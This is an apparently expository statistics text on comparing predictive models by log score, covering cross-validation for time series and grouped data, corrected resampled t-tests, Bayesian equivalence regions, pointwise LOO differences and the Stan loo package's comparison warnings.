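Repeating the tuning for every split takes a lot of computation. *SLANG* tried 30 settings for each training set and evaluated each setting by 5-fold cross-validation within that set. With the final fit, that makes 151 fits per split and 3,020 per data set. Tuning once on the full data would reduce the computation by about 95%, but the test observations would then influence the choice of settings.

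The noise variance is a tuned quantity, though this is easy to overlook. *Optimality of Sub-network Laplace Approximations* scaled its data properly but set the noise variance to the mean squared error on the test set. That does little harm there, because the paper measures how close one approximate forecast is to another. With the log score it would be a serious leak, because when normal forecasts have fixed centres and share one variance, setting that variance to the test set's mean squared error maximizes the test score.

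### Time series and maps

Using random splits assumes that a test observation is as new to the model as a future one will be. This assumption fails for a time series, because the values just before and after a test observation are usually in the training set. With a 90/10 split, both are there about 81% of the time.

*Leave-group-out cross-validation for latent Gaussian models* (2022) illustrates this with a simulated series in which each value is 0.9 times the previous one plus standard normal noise. If we ignore the small measurement error the paper adds, we can calculate the best achievable elpd for one observation.

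| What the forecast can use | Forecast variance | elpd |
|---|---|---|
| Values on both sides | 0.55 | −1.12 |
| Values up to one step before | 1 | −1.42 |
| Values up to ten steps before | 4.62 | −2.18 |

LOO estimates the figure in the first row, which is too optimistic by about a nat for forecasting ten steps ahead. The ranking of models can change too. Suppose another model ignores neighbouring values and uses a predictor known far in advance, which leaves a variance of 2 at every point. Its elpd is −1.77 whatever the task. It trails the model that relies on neighbours by 0.64 nats under LOO, but leads it by 0.42 nats at ten steps ahead.

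The remedy is leave-future-out cross-validation, which scores each observation with a model fitted only to earlier ones.

1. Choose the shortest stretch of data from which the model can reasonably learn, and fit the model to it.
2. Compute the log density of the next value, or of the value as many steps ahead as the real forecasts will reach.
3. Extend the training stretch by one observation, refit and score again, until the series ends.
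4. Average the scores.

Bürkner, Gabry and Vehtari (2019), in *Approximate leave-future-out cross-validation for Bayesian time series models*, describe how LOO lets future data influence predictions of the past. They use an approximation to avoid most of the refits that leave-future-out cross-validation requires. For predictions one step ahead, leave-future-out cross-validation gives the time-series score that Gustafsson and Villani used for US economic data. The early forecasts in this score come from short training periods, so it is biased towards simpler models, as a score from a small training fraction is.

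Using a single chronological split takes less computation. *Beliefs Beyond Posteriors* scored models on two series of counts, using both random splits and a chronological split, with the first 70% of each series for training and the last 20% for testing. The chronological split can't be redrawn, so its repeats differed only in the starting weights. Averaging over them doesn't measure how well the models would do in another period.

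Nearby spatial observations tend to be similar, so a soil sample taken ten metres from a training sample tests little more than the model's ability to interpolate. If the model has to predict for unsampled areas, the analyst should hold out whole regions. A range of values of any predictor can be held out in the same way. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) sorts each data set by one input and holds out the middle third, so that the test cases lie in a gap with no training data. It makes ten such splits, cycling through the inputs in order.

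### Known groups and new groups

The same problem arises with grouped data, where several observations come from one person, school or clinic. Baygin and colleagues describe 600 segments of brain recordings from 30 people. A random split by segment puts recordings of nearly everyone in both the training and test sets, so a model can do well by learning what each person's signal looks like. Repeating the split gives stable scores, but they mostly measure prediction for people already in the training data. To measure prediction for new people, all of a person's segments have to go in the same set, and the number of independent units is 30.

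Williams encounters a milder version of this problem in a study that classifies, second by second, whether a mouse is visible on video. The 20,343 test cases come from 176 combinations of a mouse and a two-minute clip. Neighbouring seconds are strongly correlated, so Williams averages the log probabilities within each combination and treats the 176 averages as the data.

In a hierarchical model, which gives each group its own parameter and a distribution from which all those parameters come, the choice also changes the predictive density itself. Let $\zeta_j$ be the parameter of group $j$, $\omega$ the parameters common to all groups, and $\psi$ the parameters of the distribution $g$ of group parameters. For another observation from a known group, the density is conditional on what the data say about that group:

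$$p(\tilde y_j \mid D) = \int p(\tilde y_j \mid \omega, \zeta_j)\, p(\omega, \zeta_j \mid D)\, d\omega\, d\zeta_j$$

For an observation from a new group, there are no data about its parameter, so the analyst averages over the distribution of group parameters first:

$$p(\tilde y \mid D) = \int \left[\int p(\tilde y \mid \omega, \zeta)\, g(\zeta \mid \psi)\, d\zeta\right] p(\omega, \psi \mid D)\, d\omega\, d\psi$$

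Merkle, Furr and Rabe-Hesketh (2018), in *Bayesian comparison of latent variable models*, match the density for a known group to leaving out single observations, and the density for a new group to leaving out whole groups. When they leave out a whole group, they score its observations jointly, because observations within a group are not independent.

A calculation with pupils in schools shows how much hangs on this. Let test scores vary within a school with standard deviation 1 and between schools with standard deviation 2. A second model adds a fact about each school, such as its funding, that explains three quarters of the variance between schools. Each known school has 10 pupils in the training data, and we treat the overall mean and the variances as known. The elpd for one pupil is then:

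| | Pupil in a known school | Pupil in a new school |
|---|---|---|
| Without the school predictor | −1.465 | −2.224 |
| With the school predictor | −1.462 | −1.766 |
| Gain | 0.003 | 0.458 |

Ten pupils already show how good a school is, so knowing its funding adds almost nothing when predicting another pupil's result there, but for a new school the funding is the only information available. An analyst who leaves out single pupils would probably drop a predictor that matters a great deal for new schools.

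Merkle and colleagues found a similar pattern in answers from 316 people to 24 questions about verbal aggression. They compared five models that differed only in which facts about each person they used. Scored for new people, the two models without a measure of trait anger clearly predicted worse. Scored for the same people, Monte Carlo error made the five models hard to tell apart. In another of their examples, test results from 295 Dutch students, the ranking reversed. The two models that did best for new students did worst for the students already in the data. (That comparison used the deviance information criterion, an older estimate of predictive accuracy from a single fit.)

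Merkle and colleagues recommend scoring for new groups by default in psychology, where researchers usually want conclusions that hold beyond the people they tested. Software that samples the group parameters tends to produce the known-group score unless the analyst also integrates those parameters out. Some designs need a mixture of the two approaches. For example, if new people will answer the same questions, the analyst should average over the distribution of people but keep the estimated difficulty of each question.

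*When to Repeat a Biomarker Test?* (Manathunga, Janssen and colleagues, 2026) applies new-group scoring to haemoglobin tests of blood donors. Each donor has a true level, and each fingerstick test measures it with error. Most donors have a single test, and staff repeat it mainly when the first result is below the cutoff for donating. The researchers wanted to choose between four models that assumed different shapes for the distributions of true levels and errors.

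They kept only each donor's first visit, to avoid dependence between visits and changes in haemoglobin over time, and drew a random sample of 20,000 donors for the comparison. They divided these donors into five folds, keeping each donor's measurements together. For each posterior draw from a model fitted to the other four folds, they numerically integrated over a held-out donor's true haemoglobin level to get the joint density of that donor's one or two results. They averaged this density over the draws and took the logarithm, which gave one score per donor. All four models used the same folds, which had similar shares of men, women, repeated tests and low first results.

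They also checked the method on data simulated from each of four models, with 1,000 donors for training and another 1,000 for scoring. The model that generated the data scored highest in 78%, 46%, 98% and 100% of the 50 data sets simulated from each. For the model with 46%, most of the wrong choices went to a more flexible model that contains it as a special case and, once fitted, was close to the truth.

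## Can a paired t-test over the splits be trusted?

The ordinary paired t-test can't be trusted here, because it treats the splits as independent even though they all reuse the same observations. When two models predict equally well, a paired t-test over 20 splits at 90/10 can give a significant difference in about a quarter of data sets, instead of the nominal 5%. Nadeau and Bengio (2003), in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, proposed a correction that makes the test much more reliable, but it depends on a correlation that nobody can measure from a single data set.

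### Subtracting within each split

Subtracting one model's MLPD from the other's on the same split removes the variation that both share because some splits are harder than others. If the two scores have standard deviations $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ across splits and a correlation of $r$, the variance of their difference is

$$\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2r\,\sigma_A\sigma_B$$

On the Boston Housing data, Hernández-Lobato and Adams reported standard errors of 0.089 and 0.071 over 20 splits. If the two methods' scores were uncorrelated, their difference of 0.33 would have a standard error of 0.114, so the lead would be 2.9 standard errors. If the correlation were 0.9, the standard error would be 0.040 and the lead would be 8.3 standard errors. The published averages don't show how correlated the scores were, so a paper that compares two models should report the differences as well as the separate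 scores.

### The ordinary test and its flaw

Let $d_j$ be the MLPD of model A minus that of model B on split $j$. The ordinary paired t-test takes the mean $\bar d$ and the standard deviation $s$ of the $J$ differences and computes

$$t = \frac{\bar d}{s/\sqrt{J}}$$

The analyst then compares $t$ to a Student's t distribution with $J-1$ degrees of freedom. Suppose the differences over 20 splits have a mean of 0.03 nats and a standard deviation of 0.05. The standard error is 0.0112, so $t$ is 2.68 and the p-value is about 0.015. Most readers would conclude that A predicts better.

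Dividing by $\sqrt{J}$ is right for $J$ independent measurements, but two random 90/10 splits of the same data share, on average, 90% of their training observations and 10% of their test observations. If the data set happens to contain several observations that suit A, they will keep appearing in test sets and favour A each time. The spread between splits doesn't measure this kind of luck, because it affects all of them.

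### The correction

The formula from the previous section also applies to paired differences, so the variance of their average is $(V - C)/J + C$. Here $V$ is now the variance of the difference on one split, and $C$ is the covariance between the differences on two splits.

The naive test estimates this by $s^2/J$. On average $s^2$ equals $V - C$, because variation shared by all the splits doesn't add to the spread between them. The test therefore correctly estimates the term that shrinks with $J$ but omits $C$.

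To put $C$ back, write $\rho = C/V$ for the correlation between the differences on two splits. Then $C = (V - C)\,\rho/(1-\rho)$, and

$$\text{Var}(\bar d) = (V - C)\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\right)$$

Nadeau and Bengio's correction sets $\rho$ equal to the test fraction, $n_{\text{test}}/(n_{\text{train}} + n_{\text{test}})$. With that value, $\rho/(1-\rho)$ simplifies to $n_{\text{test}}/n_{\text{train}}$, and the corrected resampled t-test is

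$$t = \frac{\bar d}{s\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{J} + \dfrac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}}}$$

again with $J-1$ degrees of freedom. For 20 splits at 90/10, the variance factor rises from 0.05 to 0.05 + 0.111 = 0.161. In the example, the standard error becomes 0.020, $t$ falls to 1.49 and the p-value rises to about 0.15. The 95% interval for the difference widens from between 0.007 and 0.053 to between −0.012 and 0.072, which includes zero.

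The gap between the two tests grows with the number of splits. The next table keeps the mean at 0.03 and the standard deviation at 0.05. Its last column gives the share of data sets in which the naive test would be significant at the 5% level if there were no true difference, assuming normal differences with a correlation of exactly 0.1.

| Splits | Naive t | Corrected t | False positives of the naive test |
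|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.34 | 1.08 | 9% |
| 20 | 2.68 | 1.49 | 26% |
| 100 | 6.00 | 1.72 | 57% |
| 1,000 | 18.97 | 1.79 | 85% |
| No limit | ∞ | 1.80 | 100% |

An analyst who keeps adding splits will therefore always reach significance with the naive test, whatever the models. The corrected statistic levels off at $(0.03/0.05) \times \sqrt{90/10} = 1.80$. The corrected test still has a small flaw, because its degrees of freedom keep rising with $J$. At 1,000 splits, it uses an almost normal distribution, as if the analyst knew the variance exactly, even if the data set has only 50 observations.

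### Where the assumed correlation comes from

The assumption is exact when neither model's predictions change with the training set. Each observation then has a fixed difference in log score, and $d_j$ is the average of these differences over the $m$ test observations. If the differences have standard deviation $\tau$ across observations, $V$ is $\tau^2/m$. Two random test sets of $m$ out of $n$ observations share $m^2/n$ on average, so the covariance between their values of $d_j$ is $\tau^2/n$. The ratio of this covariance to $V$ is $m/n$, the test fraction.

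Models with few parameters and plenty of data come close to this case, but flexible models don't. In general the value is a heuristic, and the true correlation can be higher or lower.

The correlation between splits is higher when the difference between the models depends mainly on which points they were trained on, because training sets overlap much more than test sets do. The averages of any quantity over two random 90% subsets of the data have a correlation of 0.9, so in the worst case the correlation between splits could approach 0.9 instead of 0.1.

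The correlation can also be lower. In the earlier pair of models for normal data, one has its mean fixed at 0 and the other estimates its mean from the training set. With 100 observations, a true mean of 0 and 90/10 splits, the correlation between the differences on two splits is about 0.04. The difference on a split depends largely on whether the test average and the training average fall on the same side of zero, and both averages change from split to split.

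For the worked example, the conclusion depends heavily on this number:

| Correlation between splits | t | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (naive test) | 2.68 | 0.015 |
| 0.04 | 1.98 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 (corrected test) | 1.49 | 0.15 |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 0.29 |

The difference is significant at the 5% level only if the correlation is below about 0.03. Setting $t$ to its critical value and solving for $\rho$ gives this threshold for any result. If the mean difference had been 0.10 nats with the same standard deviation, it would have stayed significant up to a correlation of 0.46, and choosing 0.1 for the correlation would hardly have mattered.

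### Why the data can't supply the missing number

Estimating the correlation would be better than assuming it. But for K-fold cross-validation, Bengio and Grandvalet (2004) proved in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation* that no estimator of the variance is unbiased for every distribution of the data.

The core of the argument is a count of unknowns. Let $n$ observations fall into folds of $m$, and let each held-out score have mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Two scores from the same fold have covariance $\omega$, because they come from the same fitted model. Two scores from different folds have covariance $\gamma$, because the training sets overlap and each observation helps to train the model that scores the other. The variance of the cross-validation average is

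$$\frac{1}{n}\sigma^2 + \frac{m-1}{n}\,\omega + \frac{n-m}{n}\,\gamma$$

With 100 observations and ten folds the weights are 0.01, 0.09 and 0.90, so even a small $\gamma$ has a large effect on the variance. An unbiased variance estimate has to combine squares and products of the scores, whose expected values are $\sigma^2 + \mu^2$, $\omega + \mu^2$ and $\gamma + \mu^2$. To match the three terms above, their weights must be $1/n$, $(m-1)/n$ and $(n-m)/n$. These add up to 1, so the estimate is too large by $\mu^2$ on average. Removing $\mu^2$ would require a pair of scores known to be uncorrelated, which cross-validation on one data set doesn't provide.

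In numerical experiments for the 2003 conference version, Bengio and Grandvalet also found that naive estimators can grossly underestimate the variance. The theorem means that every test over folds or splits needs an assumption about the models or the data, though it doesn't rule out estimators that work well for particular models or in large samples.

Nadeau and Bengio also proposed the conservative z-test, which obtains the variance by creating two samples that really are independent. To compare two models, it works as follows.

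1. Divide the data at random into two halves.
2. Within each half, make $K$ random splits, and average the paired differences.
3. Square the gap between the two averages.
4. Repeat with $R$ new divisions, add up the squares and divide by $2R$.

The halves share no observations, so the expected squared gap between their averages is twice the variance of one average. The analyst divides the mean difference from the full data by the square root of the estimated variance. But this estimate is for a data set half as large, where the variance is usually higher, so the test is too cautious. It also needs $(2R+1)K$ fits per model.

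### How the tests performed in simulations

In *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms* (1998), Dietterich showed that the paired t-test over random splits finds false differences so often that he advised never using it. He simulated pairs of classifiers with equal error rates and counted how often each of five tests found a difference, using the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong classification and 0 for a right one. A t-test over the folds of 10-fold cross-validation found false differences somewhat too often.

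Dietterich proposed the 5×2 test, which repeats two-fold cross-validation five times. It divides the difference between the models on the first of the ten test sets by a standard error computed from all five rounds. Its false-positive rate was acceptable, but Dietterich could not compare it with the corrected t-test, which did not exist yet. Nadeau and Bengio later compared seven methods on one real and two simulated problems and found that the correction considerably improved the t-test over splits.

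Bayle, Janson and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error*, object that the popular t-tests, including the corrected one, "have no correctness guarantees". They prove a central limit theorem for K-fold cross-validation. As the data set grows, the cross-validation average becomes normally distributed around the average error of the $K$ fitted models, and its variance can be estimated from the individual held-out scores. The theorem can also be used to compare two algorithms, by applying it to the difference between their losses on each observation.

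The theorem requires stable learning algorithms, meaning that replacing one training observation changes the loss on a new observation very little. Bayle and colleagues list nearest-neighbour methods, decision trees, ensembles and some uses of stochastic gradient descent as algorithms that can qualify. How stable an algorithm has to be depends on how much the loss varies between observations. When two models are compared, the relevant loss is the difference between their losses, which varies little if they predict almost the same thing, so the condition is then harder to satisfy.

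Their theorem covers the log score as well as their typical examples of a loss, squared error and 0-1 loss, provided that extreme values are rare enough (a bounded moment of order higher than two suffices). In experiments on particle-physics and flight-delay data, their intervals were narrower and their tests more powerful than those of the most popular alternatives. For ridge regression, they also tried an interval with a guarantee at every sample size. Its narrowest version was 91 times as wide as the widest of their own intervals.

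In the largest comparison, *Constructing Confidence Intervals for "the" Generalization Error*, Schulz-Kümpel, Fischer and colleagues (2024) tested 13 methods for computing confidence intervals on 19 prediction problems with seven learning algorithms. For each combination they usually drew 500 data sets, computed a 95% interval on each and counted how often the interval contained the true error, which they measured on 100,000 further observations. These intervals are for one model's error rather than the difference between two models, so the results bear only indirectly on a paired test.

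Their main results use 0-1 loss for classification and squared error for regression. On those losses the corrected resampled t had excellent average coverage with 90/10 splits, and the 90/10 ratio was the only sensible one they tried. They advise at least 25 splits, because intervals from fewer are noticeably wider. The 5×2 method did worse. Its models train on only half of the data, so for random forests the coverage started near 90% on small data sets and fell sharply on larger ones. The methods they recommend differ greatly in cost:

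| Method | Setting | Fits per model |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected resampled t | more than 100 observations, 25 splits | 25 |
| Conservative z | more than 100 observations, $R=10$, $K=5$ | 105 |
| Conservative z | up to 100 observations, $R=25$, $K=10$ | 510 |
| Nested cross-validation | up to 100 observations, 25 repeats, five folds | 625 |

Bates and colleagues proposed nested cross-validation, which runs a second cross-validation inside each training set and estimates the error from the gap between its result and the score on the held-out fold.

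With 10,000 observations, the corrected test's coverage for decision trees got worse as the number of splits rose. A plausible cause is a correlation above the assumed 0.1, since trees can change a lot when the training data change a little. All the recommended methods tended to do worse for learning procedures with a lot of randomness in the fitting and tuning, such as the usual way of training neural networks.

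The most relevant result for an MLPD comes from a side analysis of classification problems with 500 observations, in which Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues compared 0-1 loss, the Brier score and log loss (the log score with its sign reversed). Log loss, the only one of the three without an upper bound, had the worst coverage.

They did not score predictive densities for continuous outcomes. The closest loss they used was squared error, which ranks models the same way as the log score if all the normal forecasts share one fixed variance. On three regression problems, with outliers, heavy tails or strongly correlated predictors, every method's intervals had poor coverage under squared error, and they left these problems out of the main results. Coverage improved considerably when they capped the largest errors. The log score has no cap, so coverage for an MLPD is probably worse than the good coverage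 in the main results.

### Ranks instead of averages

Some analysts replace the t-test with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which doesn't assume that the differences are normal. It ranks the differences by absolute size and compares the rank sums of the positive and negative ones. But it also requires independent differences, so it doesn't fix the dependence problem that the t-test has over splits. In the case with no true difference and a correlation of 0.1, it would reject about as often over 20 splits as the naive t-test does.

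Wilcoxon's signed-rank test can also favour the model with the lower MLPD, because it uses the ranks of the differences instead of their mean. Suppose A beats B by about 0.02 nats on 18 splits and loses by about 0.30 on the other two, whose test sets include an observation that A predicts very badly. A's mean difference is −0.012, so B has the higher MLPD. But the ranks of A's 18 wins add up to 171 and those of its two losses to only 39, so the test favours A with a p-value of about 0.01.

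### A region of practical equivalence

A p-value above 0.05 doesn't show that two models are equally good. Alessio Benavoli, Giorgio Corani and colleagues (2017), in *Time for a Change*, recommend a Bayesian analysis that can support that conclusion. The analyst chooses a region of practical equivalence, a range of differences too small to matter. The Bayesian correlated t-test then gives the probability that the true mean difference lies above, inside or below that range.

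With the usual uninformative prior, the posterior distribution of the mean difference is a Student's t with $J-1$ degrees of freedom, centred on $\bar d$, with scale

$$s\sqrt{\frac{1}{J} + \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}}$$

Benavoli and colleagues again set $\rho$ to the test fraction. The arithmetic is therefore the same as in the corrected t-test, and so is the weakness. For the worked example the scale is 0.020, which gives these probabilities:

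| Region of practical equivalence | A better | Equivalent | B better |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | | 8% |
| −0.01 to 0.01 nats | 83% | 14% | 3% |
| −0.05 to 0.05 nats | 17% | 83% | under 0.1% |

Without a region, the 8% is half the corrected p-value. With the wide region, the same 20 differences suggest that the models are probably equivalent. The analyst must therefore choose the region before seeing the results.

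Benavoli and colleagues treat two classifiers as equivalent when their accuracies are within one percentage point. The log score has no comparable convention. A difference of 0.01 nats per observation is a factor of 1.01 in density for a typical observation, which is negligible in a single forecast. Over 1,000 independent observations, it adds up to 10 nats, a factor of about 22,000 in the joint density. A sensible range of differences to treat as equivalent depends on what the forecasts are for, and it must be in nats per observation because the test uses per-observation averages.

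### Comparisons over many data sets

Researchers who propose a new method usually want to show that it does better in general, not just on one data set. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (Janez Demšar, 2006) recommends testing across data sets, with one average score per method on each. Separate data sets don't share observations, so the dependence between splits no longer affects the test, and the splits only have to make each average reliable. Pooling 20 splits from each of ten data sets into 200 differences brings the problem back, because the sample size is still ten.

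To compare two methods across data sets, Demšar prefers Wilcoxon's signed-rank test. Suppose the new method wins on nine of ten data sets. A sign test, which only counts wins, gives a p-value of 0.02. Wilcoxon's test gives 0.004 if the single loss is the smallest of the ten differences in size, and 0.08 if it is the largest.

The size of an MLPD difference also depends on how noisy the data set is, as an earlier example showed. Ranks limit this effect, since the largest difference can't get a rank above ten. But the least noisy data sets will still tend to get the highest ranks.

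For three or more methods, Demšar recommends Friedman's test, which ranks the methods within each data set and so avoids comparing the sizes of differences across data sets. If it finds a difference, a follow-up test by Nemenyi identifies which pairs of methods differ. With six methods and ten data sets, the average ranks of two methods must differ by at least 2.4, out of a possible 5, for the test to find a difference between them. Ten data sets, about as many as papers on Bayesian neural networks typically use, are therefore enough to detect only very consistent differences. Adding or removing a third method can also change the average ranks of the other two, and so change whether the test finds a difference between them.

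*Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (Corani, Benavoli and colleagues, 2017) uses one hierarchical model for both the scores from each split and the variation between data sets. Each data set has its own true mean difference, drawn from a common distribution, and its splits have the same assumed correlation as before. The fitted model gives the probability that one method will be better than, equivalent to or worse than the other on a new data set of the same kind.

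It also pulls each data set's estimate towards the others. The corrected estimate in the worked example is 0.03, with a standard error of 0.02. If the true differences on comparable data sets vary around 0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.01, the combined estimate is 0.014, with a standard error of 0.009. This protects against a lucky result on one small data set, but only if the data sets are comparable. If their noise levels differ greatly, the common distribution of differences will largely reflect those levels, so it is safer to group similar data sets before fitting the model.

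## Can the test be run on single observations instead?

Yes, the analyst can use one difference in log score per held-out observation, instead of one per split, and estimate the uncertainty from the spread of those differences. This removes the need to assume a correlation between splits. It treats the differences as independent, which is right for a single held-out test set but only approximately right for cross-validation. The standard error is usually good if the models predict differently, the data have no extreme outliers and there are at least about a hundred observations.

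### A difference for every observation

For observation $i$, the pointwise difference between models A and B is

$$d_i = \log p_A(y_i \mid D_{-i}) - \log p_B(y_i \mid D_{-i})$$

where $D_{-i}$ is the training data, which doesn't include $y_i$. The mean of the differences is the difference in MLPD, and their sum estimates the difference in summed elpd. If $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the $n$ differences, the standard error is $s_d/\sqrt{n}$ for the mean and $s_d\sqrt{n}$ for the sum. The ratio of the difference to its standard error is the same on both scales.

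In the example with held-out values 0.5, 1 and 4, the differences are 0.60, 0.32 and −5.31. Their mean is −1.46, with a standard error of 1.92. Model B's lead is therefore less than one standard error, as one might expect when it comes entirely from one observation.

With a single test set, both fitted models stay fixed while the test observations vary, so the ordinary paired t-test applies to the $d_i$. The result holds only for those two fitted models, not for the modelling procedures that produced them.

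Repeated splits need more care because they can test the same observation more than once. Twenty 90/10 splits of the Boston Housing data produce about 1,020 differences from 506 observations. If each observation's difference hardly changes between splits, treating all 1,020 as independent makes the standard error too small by a factor of about 1.4. The analyst should first average each observation's differences over the splits that tested it, or use K-fold cross-validation. When neither model's predictions change with the training set, the corrected t-test's standard error also approaches $s_d/\sqrt{n}$ as the number of splits grows.

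### Why overlapping intervals mislead

Some analysts compute a separate interval for each model's score and check whether the intervals overlap. This wastes most of the information in the data. Suppose 40% of a group of voters support a party, and one model gives each voter a 0.41 probability of supporting it while another gives 0.44. According to *Survey Statistics* (2026), a blog post on polling, the first model's expected log score is only 0.0031 nats higher, although errors of a few points matter in politics.

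The first model's log score is −0.892 for a supporter and −0.528 for anyone else, which gives a standard deviation of 0.178. The second model's scores have a standard deviation of 0.118. The difference between the two models' scores is −0.071 for a supporter and 0.052 for anyone else, so its standard deviation is 0.060. If the analyst uses these differences, the expected lead reaches 1.96 standard errors with about 1,500 voters, whereas separate 95% intervals for the two models would stop overlapping only at about 36,000.

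Williams shows for squared error why subtraction removes so much noise, and the same algebra works for the log score of normal forecasts. Let both models predict with variance $\sigma^2$, centred on $f_A$ and $f_B$, and let $\mu$ be the true mean. Then

$$d = \frac{(f_B-\mu)^2 - (f_A-\mu)^2 + 2(f_A-f_B)(y-\mu)}{2\sigma^2}$$

Each model's score contains $(y-\mu)^2$, which is large for any observation that is hard to predict. This term cancels in the difference between the two models' scores. The remaining noise is proportional to the distance between the two forecasts, so it shrinks as the models become more alike.

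Checking whether the intervals overlap would be too strict even if the two scores were independent. Two 95% intervals with equal standard errors stop overlapping when the gap exceeds 3.92 standard errors, but a test of the difference requires a gap of only 2.77. Williams notes that machine learning reporting guidelines mainly call for error bars on each algorithm, which don't account for pairing.

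### Counting independent observations

The formula for the standard error assumes that the $n$ differences are independent. Williams reduced 20,343 correlated test cases from the mouse videos to 176 averages. Treating every second as independent could make the standard error up to 11 times too small. Sivula and colleagues expect something similar when an analyst leaves out whole groups and scores each group jointly. This gives one score per group, so the reliability of the standard error probably depends on the number of groups.

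Williams compares a logistic regression with three other classifiers that decide whether the mouse is visible. The logistic regression beats a support vector machine by a mean of 0.34 nats, with a t statistic of 7.06 and a p-value of $3.7 \times 10^{-11}$. Because t grows with the number of observations, Williams also divides the mean difference by the standard deviation of the differences. This gives an effect size of 0.53, which is medium by the usual convention. In the comparison with a neural network, t is 0.87 and the effect size is 0.066.

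A support vector machine's outputs are poor probabilities, so Williams recalibrated all four classifiers by passing their scores through a sigmoid curve with an adjustable offset and slope. After that, the lead over the support vector machine was no longer conclusive, and neither were the other two comparisons. The t-test had correctly detected a difference in log score, but that difference came largely from how the support vector machine's scores were converted to probabilities. To find out which classifier uses the data better, an analyst needs to calibrate both first, on data outside the test set.

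The differences were also skewed. Their median was 0.51, and a few cases where the support vector machine did much better pulled the mean down to 0.34. Williams suggests modelling such differences with a heavy-tailed Student's t distribution. This limits the influence of extreme cases, but it also moves the estimate towards the median, whereas a difference in elpd is a mean.

### The normal approximation in leave-one-out cross-validation

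In LOO, the sum of the $d_i$ estimates how much better model A would predict $n$ new observations. Statisticians usually express the uncertainty as a normal distribution centred on that sum, with standard deviation $s_d\sqrt{n}$, which also gives a probability that A predicts better. They have used this approximation since at least the 1980s, but Aki Vehtari (2020), in *more limitations of cross validation and actionable recommendations*, found surprisingly little theoretical work on whether it is valid.

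Sivula and colleagues did that work in a paper published in a journal in 2025. They found the approximation unreliable when the models make similar predictions, when outliers show that the models are misspecified, and when there are few observations. The scores are not independent, because the training sets overlap. The true difference in elpd between two fitted models also depends on the same data as the estimate, and the spread of the $d_i$ can't show how the two vary together.

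The error (the LOO estimate minus the true difference) can be calculated exactly when the data come from a linear regression with normal noise and both models are linear regressions with flat priors on their coefficients and a fixed noise variance. The error is then a quadratic function of the noise, so its mean, variance and skewness have formulas. Skewness measures asymmetry and is zero for a normal distribution and negative if the longer tail is on the left.

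Predictors that both models share have no effect on the error. But if the larger model adds a predictor that has no effect on the outcome, the skewness of the error tends to $-2^{3/2}$, or about −2.83, as $n$ grows, so more data do not make the error normal.

The earlier pair of models for normal data shows where this number comes from. Model A fixes the mean at 0, which is correct, and model B estimates it with a flat prior. The noise variance is 1. Let $Z = \sqrt{n}\,\bar y$ be the sample average in units of its standard error. It follows a standard normal distribution whatever the size of the data set. In large samples:

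1. Model B centres its forecasts on $\bar y$ instead of 0, which costs it $\bar y^2/2$ nats per new observation. A's true lead over $n$ new observations is therefore $Z^2/2$.
2. On the observed data, B fits better by $Z^2/2$. Leaving each observation out costs B about 1 nat in total, so the LOO estimate of A's lead is $1 - Z^2/2$.
3. The error is the estimate minus the truth, $1 - Z^2$. Its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1.41. The skewness of $Z^2$ is 2.83, so that of the error is −2.83.
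4. The pointwise differences vary mainly through $-y_i\bar y$, so the standard error that the analyst computes is about $|Z|$.

A sample average far from zero therefore makes B look better while making it worse. The table shows three possible data sets, with all values in summed nats.

| $Z$ | LOO estimate of A's lead | Computed standard error | A's true lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
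| 1 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | −1.00 | 2.0 | 2.00 |

At $Z = 0.2$, the estimate is almost five standard errors from zero, although the two models make practically the same predictions. The computed standard error is below the correct 1.41 in 84% of data sets, and a nominal 95% interval contains the true lead in only about 66% of them. LOO also prefers the larger model in 16% of data sets, however large $n$ is. Sivula and colleagues cite Jun Shao's 1993 proof of the same kind of inconsistency for squared error.

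Picking the wrong model here makes predictions only slightly worse. At $Z = 2$, B loses 2 nats in total, or 0.0002 per observation with 10,000 observations. But LOO is a poor way to find out whether the extra predictor has any effect. For that, Sivula and colleagues suggest looking at the posterior distribution of its coefficient in the larger model.

If the predictor does have an effect, the expected difference grows in proportion to $n$, the error grows only as $\sqrt{n}$, and the skewness goes to zero. If the effect is weak, this can take a lot of data.

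Sivula and colleagues also ran simulations in which the models had to estimate the noise variance. For each setting, they drew 2,000 data sets of 16 to 1,024 observations. The computed standard error was mostly too small when there were few observations or the extra predictor had little effect. They found the same pattern with 10-fold cross-validation, Poisson regression and a spline model. With 128 observations and a coefficient of 0.5, the normal approximation was good.

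They also tried the Bayesian bootstrap, which estimates the uncertainty by randomly weighting the pointwise differences $d_i$. It could in principle capture skewness, but it was no better than the normal approximation, because the skewness of the $d_i$ is a poor indicator of the skewness of the error.

Outliers cause a different problem. When one observation's mean was 20 standard deviations from where it should have been, the LOO difference was often biased, in a direction that varied with the setting. A symmetric interval around a biased estimate can't be well calibrated, even if its width is correct. The remedy is to check and improve the models before comparing scores.

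### The warnings in Stan's software

Stan's *loo* package now prints warnings based on this work. Version 2.10.0, released in June 2026, added three columns to the package's comparison table, according to its release notes (*loo 2.10.1*, 2026). The first gives the probability that a model predicts worse than the top-ranked one, calculated with the normal approximation. The second warns that this probability may be unreliable, and the third reports problems with the importance sampling used to compute the scores.

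As Stan's glossary explains, the warning about the comparison has two triggers:

- With fewer than 100 observations, the standard error is probably too small. The glossary suggests doubling it as a rough correction.
- If the summed difference is below 4 nats, the models predict about equally well, and skewness can make the probability unreliable even in large data sets.

If both conditions hold, the table shows only the first. The package ranks the models before computing the probability, so the probability is always at least 0.5, and a value of 0.5 means the two models are indistinguishable.

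A user's question under Vehtari's announcement, *New loo package CRAN release v.2.10.0*, shows why the warning about small differences matters. The user had written the same model in two ways, with practically identical predictions. The summed difference was −0.1 and its standard error rounded to 0.0. As in the first row of the table above, the tiny standard error led to a high probability, here 1.00, that the second version was worse. The user's table did flag the difference as below 4.

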